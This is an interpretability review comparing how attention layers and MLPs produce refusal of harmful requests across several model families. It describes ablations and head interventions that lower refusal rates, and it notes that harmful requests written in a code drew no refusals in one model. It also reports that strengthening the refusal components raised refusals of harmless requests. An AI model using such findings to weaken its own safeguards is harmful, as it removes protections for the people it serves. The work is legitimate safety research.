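*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with MLPs across whole networks in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair had a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and the models had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They first trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only what each attention layer or MLP added to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the probes on attention outputs had a higher AUROC than those on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Adding an early attention layer's output also made the two kinds of request easier to separate in the residual stream, while adding an MLP's output made almost no difference.

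To measure refusal, they used the logit lens to compare a set of refusal words $R$ with a set of compliance words $C$:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(x)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(x)}$$

Here $z_w(x)$ is the logit that word $w$ would have if the network stopped at $x$. A component's refusal writing is the change in $E$ when its output is added to the stream. Suppose an MLP raises $E$ from −1 to 2 on harmful requests and from −1 to 0 on harmless ones. Its refusal writing is 3 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 2.

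In all 18 instruction-trained models, the MLPs did more harm-selective writing in total than attention did. The table compares the models before and after training. Cancellation is negative writing divided by positive writing, and specificity compares positive writing towards refusal words with positive writing towards matched sets of other words.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
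| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |
| Cancellation, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Cancellation, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Specificity, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

An even spread would put 25% of the writing in the final quarter, so the base models show no concentration there. Training increased the MLPs' total writing in all 18 pairs but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read. This supports the idea that models already distinguish harmful requests after pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them to refuse those requests.

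The size of the rise from 23% to 64% is less certain because Weng and colleagues measured the two kinds of model under different conditions. They gave the instruction-trained models a chat template and measured just before the answer, but gave the base models plain input and measured at its end. In six pairs of models, they also gave both models the same input and measured at the same position. MLP writing still increased in every pair, but its distribution over the layers varied.

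*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar order in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The middle layers represented harm similarly across languages, and most of the change that accompanied refusal came later, along a nearly orthogonal direction. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 increased support for refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. But Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by adding a harmfulness direction, so the result may depend on the model or on where and how strongly one adds the direction.

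In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues could still detect harmfulness during reasoning, but a strong refusal signal appeared only just before the answer. They conclude that the models delay writing this signal. However, their score measures support for refusal words as the next token, and such words rarely come next in a sentence of reasoning. The models could compute the decision to refuse earlier and store it in a form the score doesn't detect.

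### Blocking the route from attention to MLPs

Weng and colleagues also tested whether one stage causally affects the other. For each pair of matched requests, they replaced the outputs of selected attention layers in the harmless run with those from the harmful run. They then repeated the experiment while restoring the outputs of selected later MLPs to their original values from the harmless run. The table gives the number of refusals on 100 harmless requests when the model answered without reasoning first.

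| Model | No change | Attention outputs replaced | Later MLP outputs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, putting attention outputs from harmful requests into harmless ones caused refusals, and restoring the later MLPs prevented most of them. This is good evidence for a route from attention through MLPs. Putting harmless attention outputs into harmful requests had smaller effects on behaviour in Llama and Qwen3. Qwen3.5 did not follow the pattern, and the effects on answers nearly disappeared in the models tested with reasoning turned on.

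Restoring any later component might have weakened the effect, so the researchers used new pairs to compare restoring MLPs with restoring attention at the same layers. In the three models that followed the pattern, restoring MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the shift in the refusal score. Restoring attention removed at most 19%, and in two models it increased the shift.

The choice of MLPs mattered less in Gemma than in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, the selected MLPs removed more than twice as much of the shift as a random set of later MLPs. In Gemma, when outputs from harmful runs were put into harmless runs, the figures were 82% for the selected MLPs and 74% for the random set. The route therefore seems to pass through many MLPs in Gemma, and the experiment doesn't isolate a small group that produces the refusal.

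### Why attention can appear to carry the signal

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They examined which attention layers and MLPs build the refusal direction in four models, and found that individual attention layers made the largest contributions. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen3 4B wrote against the direction.

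Directional ablation normally removes the refusal direction from the whole residual stream. Siu and colleagues instead removed it from the outputs of a set of individual components, and dropped components from the set as long as the effect on refusals stayed nearly the same. The remaining sets contained 28% to 48% of the components before the chosen layer and reproduced 88% to 101% of the usual effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from all the other components had almost no effect. In Qwen3 4B, doing so still produced 35% of the usual effect, so its refusal signal is more redundant.

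Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies examining different layers. The number of components in Siu and colleagues' analysis implies that they stopped roughly halfway through each network, between layers 13 and 19, so they did not cover the final quarter, where Weng and colleagues found most of the MLP writing.

Siu and colleagues also measured something different from Weng and colleagues. They measured projection onto a middle-layer direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, whereas Weng and colleagues measured support for refusal words. The refusal direction may still largely represent harm in the middle layers. *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers.

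A small example shows how both results can be right. Let the first coordinate of the residual stream represent harm and the second represent support for refusal words. On a harmful request, an early attention layer writes $(3, 0)$ and a middle MLP writes $(0.5, 0)$. A late MLP then reads the first coordinate and writes $(0, 4)$. Halfway through the model, most of the harm coordinate has come from attention. At the end, all of the support for refusal words has come from the late MLP, but that MLP depends on the attention layer's output, without which the harm coordinate would be much smaller.

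The sets of components that Siu and colleagues kept included more MLPs than attention layers in every model, with nine MLPs and two attention layers in Phi-4-mini. These counts don't show which components contribute most, because a few attention layers can each make a large contribution while many MLPs make small ones.

Studies still disagree about how much MLPs contribute. Frank also measured the push towards refusal words at the output, but attributed only about 23% of it to MLPs in Qwen3 8B. That share rose to about 61% on prompts about a single topic, so it depends on the prompts. The low figure could be because most of Frank's political prompts did not lead to refusals, or because Frank compared refusal words with the first word of a specific answer instead of a general set of compliance words. Applying both measures to the same harmful requests in the same model would show which difference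 matters.

### From internal effects to actual refusals

A component can change an internal score without changing the model's answer. To test for this, Frank intervened on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and counted how often the model refused harmful requests. An automated rule scored the first test, and people who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer scored the second.

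| Heads changed | Refusals, automated (of 30) | Refusals, human-scored (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 33 |
| Gate head | 30 | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 28 | 30 |
| 26 heads in several layers | 18 | 14 |
| 10 heads in several layers | – | 8 |

Removing the gate made almost no difference, which isn't surprising because replacing its activation closed only about 3% of the gap in loss. The larger interventions show that heads in several layers jointly affect refusal, but not that the gate controls those heads in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, a similar intervention on several groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

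Removing the gate may understate its ability to cause refusals. Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 harmful requests written in a code, and the gate activated only weakly on them. After Frank inserted the gate's activation from the same requests in plain text, the automated rule classified 58 answers as refusals. Nobody checked those answers by hand. The same experiment produced no refusals in Qwen3 8B, though the political prompts used for that model rarely led to refusals anyway.

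Frank's internal measurements also didn't predict which answers an intervention would change. Across all the interventions, refusals correlated moderately with the residual stream's projection onto a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests ($r = 0.43$), but within each intervention the correlation was close to zero. The projection could therefore only distinguish strong interventions from weak ones.

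Chu and colleagues also strengthened the components they had found. When they made this change permanent, the average share of safe answers under optimised attacks rose from 43% to about 70%, even though the attacks had been optimised against the changed models. But five of the six models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded risky. In Mistral, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 32% to 48%. The components influence refusal, but strengthening them doesn't make the model better at deciding which requests to refuse.

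### Comparison with the name circuit

Researchers understand the name circuit in GPT-2 small in much more detail than refusal. Wang and colleagues assigned functions to 26 heads, traced connections into their queries, keys and values, and ran them with all other heads ablated. The main refusal experiments change some components and leave the rest of the network running, so they identify parts of the mechanism but don't test whether those parts are enough to produce a refusal. The sets that Siu and colleagues found account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and each component in them is a whole attention layer or MLP. The account of the name circuit doesn't explain the MLPs, but leaving them unexplained matters more for refusal, where MLPs appear to do much of the final writing to the residual stream.

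It is also harder to say that the refusal components are specific to refusal. Random controls show only that they affect refusal more than most components do. For the name circuit, researchers could also confirm what several heads do by testing them on random tokens, and then predict that repeating both names would cause errors. The closest equivalent for refusal is that detection heads attend to the harmful word in a pair, but Chu and colleagues selected the heads for doing this, so it isn't independent evidence of their role.

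The evidence on refusal covers a wider range of models. In several model families, information moves from attention that detects harm to later components that favour refusal, although exceptions in Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 suggest that the route varies. The evidence for a gate head, which triggers later heads, is narrower. Frank screened nine more models for candidates but didn't test whether later heads depend on them. In four pairs of models, the best candidate in the larger model was 79% to 99% of the way through the network, which leaves few later heads for it to trigger.

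The studies rarely examine the same components, so they seldom directly replicate each other. One possible match is in Phi-4-mini, where Frank's gate is in layer 13, one of only two attention layers in the set that Siu and colleagues found independently. But the layer has 24 heads, so the match could be a coincidence. To test whether both studies found the same mechanism, one could remove the refusal direction from the gate's output alone, then do the same to the layer's other heads instead, and compare the results.
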